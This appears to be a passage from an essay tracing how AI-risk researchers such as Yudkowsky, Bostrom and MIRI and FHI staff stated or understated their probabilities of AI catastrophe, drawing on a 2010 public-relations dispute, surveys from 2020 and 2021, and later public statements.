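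Jonah S. objected most to a remark about who could replace Yudkowsky, not to a prediction of doom. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety, and that he knew of only one person, a colleague he named, who could recognise another Yudkowsky. Readers could easily take this to mean that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. The dispute is therefore better evidence of how outsiders saw the institute's general confidence than of how likely its members thought catastrophe was.

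In the discussion that followed, Jonah S. said staff should not express controversial views without abundant evidence, and that Yudkowsky projected unreasonable confidence. One reader replied that people can't choose how confident they are, and that changing how confident they appear is equivalent to lying. Another warned that a speaker who softens a message to please one audience may lose a more important one, and that people would ask what the speaker really thought. Jonah S. answered that organisations normally reveal some things only when asked.

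Both sides had a point, because leaving a belief out is different from misstating it. The institute's 2010 overview used the cautious word "could" and left out how likely Yudkowsky thought disaster was. If he had thought it 95% likely and written "10%", he would have misled readers. He did sound different in different outlets, as we would expect if manner of speaking mattered, but his stronger sentences on LessWrong are better evidence of what he believed. We can't tell from the dispute whether he would have agreed that toning them down was dishonest.

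Strong words didn't always go with high probabilities, even on LessWrong. One participant doubted that takeoff would be sudden, but estimated a 30% chance that at least one of the first couple of dozen takeoffs would be. The participant multiplied this by a 10% chance that the safeguards would be inadequate and another 10% chance that the AI would then turn on people, and called the resulting 0.3% chance of disaster completely unacceptable.

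Jonah S. later took back part of his criticism. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* (October 2010), he wrote that his series of posts had in a sense been a failure, and admitted the irony of having begun it by asking the institute to pay more attention to public relations. In a note added to the original post in February 2014, he wrote that he still thought his concerns had been legitimate, but that he had based them on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute and they no longer applied to MIRI.

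### People who shaded their estimates

There is some direct evidence, though from years later, that people in the field lower their numbers for certain audiences. In August 2020, a research scholar at FHI surveyed people working on AI safety and long-term strategy. One respondent later recalled being uneasy that honest answers would make the whole community look strange. The respondent was giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, but answered honestly anyway and believed the survey was anonymous.

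The same respondent recalled talking to two people who might have been put off by high numbers, and noticing afterwards that the probabilities given for AI transforming the world within ten years had been uncharacteristically low. Those estimates concerned timing rather than the risk of catastrophe. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that someone can understate a probability without deciding to.

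A MIRI employee who ran another survey in 2021 suggested several reasons why pessimists might keep quiet. A researcher who calls a danger likely, rather than unlikely but worth attention, sounds less like a careful scientist and more like a prophet of doom. Researchers may also worry about starting a panic or having to defend an unusual opinion at length. The employee thought similar pressures had led many scientists to understate the danger of COVID in early 2020.

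That survey also allows a fairer comparison between institutions than anything from before 2015. It went to researchers at MIRI, FHI and several other organisations, and 44 people replied. They all estimated the chance, with no time limit, that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Respondents could remain anonymous.

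| Respondents, 2021 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| No affiliation given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone except MIRI and those who gave no affiliation | 28% | 26% |
| All | 40% | 30% |

The survey is good evidence that MIRI researchers really were more pessimistic in 2021 than researchers at the other organisations. If the groups had differed only in how they spoke in public, their answers should have been close together, but they were not. Everyone answered the same question, so differences in events or dates can't explain the gap. But only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and the published breakdown does not list FHI separately. Researchers' beliefs may also have changed a great deal between 2012 and 2021.

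It is less clear that anonymity raises estimates. This survey's results were higher than most public estimates, as we would expect if people had been understating their estimates in public. But earlier anonymous surveys, including the one at FHI's 2008 conference, had produced lower figures, so anonymity alone does not explain the result. Some respondents had probably followed an online discussion of the subject, and they may have known that the person asking was pessimistic.

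In another survey of the same field, apparently the one from 2020 that had made the respondent uneasy, 75 people gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. These answers were lower than those in the MIRI employee's survey, even though this question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made them higher. Part of the reason may be that only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the other survey. The form may also have mattered, because it offered fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have suggested that low answers were normal.

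### What they said later

By the 2020s, people in the field used the slang term "p(doom)" for these estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. People usually give their p(doom) without specifying a date or a condition.

Yudkowsky became much more openly pessimistic. On April Fools' Day 2022, he announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity", because he no longer expected humanity to survive. The date left readers room to wonder how literally to take the post, but his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is clearly meant literally. One reviewer understood Yudkowsky and Soares to think that people would lose to a superintelligence about as surely as a human would lose to the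 chess program Stockfish.

We can't tell from these statements what he believed before 2015. His 2011 minimum of 10% sounds much less bleak, but he may have been just as pessimistic then and less willing to say so. By 2022, however, he had also watched AI advance quickly while the safety problem remained unsolved, which would have given anyone with his views reason to worry more.

Bostrom moved in a different direction, at least in his choice of subject. On the web page for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) says *Superintelligence* focused on what might happen if AI development goes wrong, and asks what happens if it goes right. This supports what he told The Register about his reasons for dwelling on the dangers. But the new subject doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind. According to one viewer's paraphrase of an interview from around that time, he said his estimate of the probability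 of doom had gone up, at least when he counted dangers other than AI. He also thought slow and medium-speed takeoffs had become more credible relative to fast ones. In another interview, he reportedly worried that fear of AI might go too far and stop people from ever building a superintelligence, which he thought would be tragic.

WIRED's *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, an interview from May 2026, describes a new paper in which Bostrom argues that a small chance of AI annihilating all humans might be worth taking, because advanced AI could free people from their "universal death sentence". The interviewer calls this quite a leap from his earlier work. It is less of a leap from his 2014 remark that it would be bad news if superintelligence were impossible. He did not say in either case how large he thought the risk was. The paper is about how much risk is worth accepting,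 and a person could agree with its argument while thinking the actual risk was far too high.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, disagreed more directly with Yudkowsky and Soares in his response to their book. He called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gave 1–40% as an example. The reviewer who mentioned Stockfish lists Shulman, who had worked with both institutes, at 20%. These are public statements, and neither man was trying to sound reassuring.

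Comparing estimates under the same conditions also makes less difference now than it did before 2015, because many people expect somebody to build a superintelligence fairly soon. The reviewer put the chance of this at 90% and the overall chance of a misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. If somebody does build a superintelligence, the reviewer's estimate of catastrophe rises only to 2.9%. The reviewer and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about what a superintelligence would do and whether people could make it safe in time.
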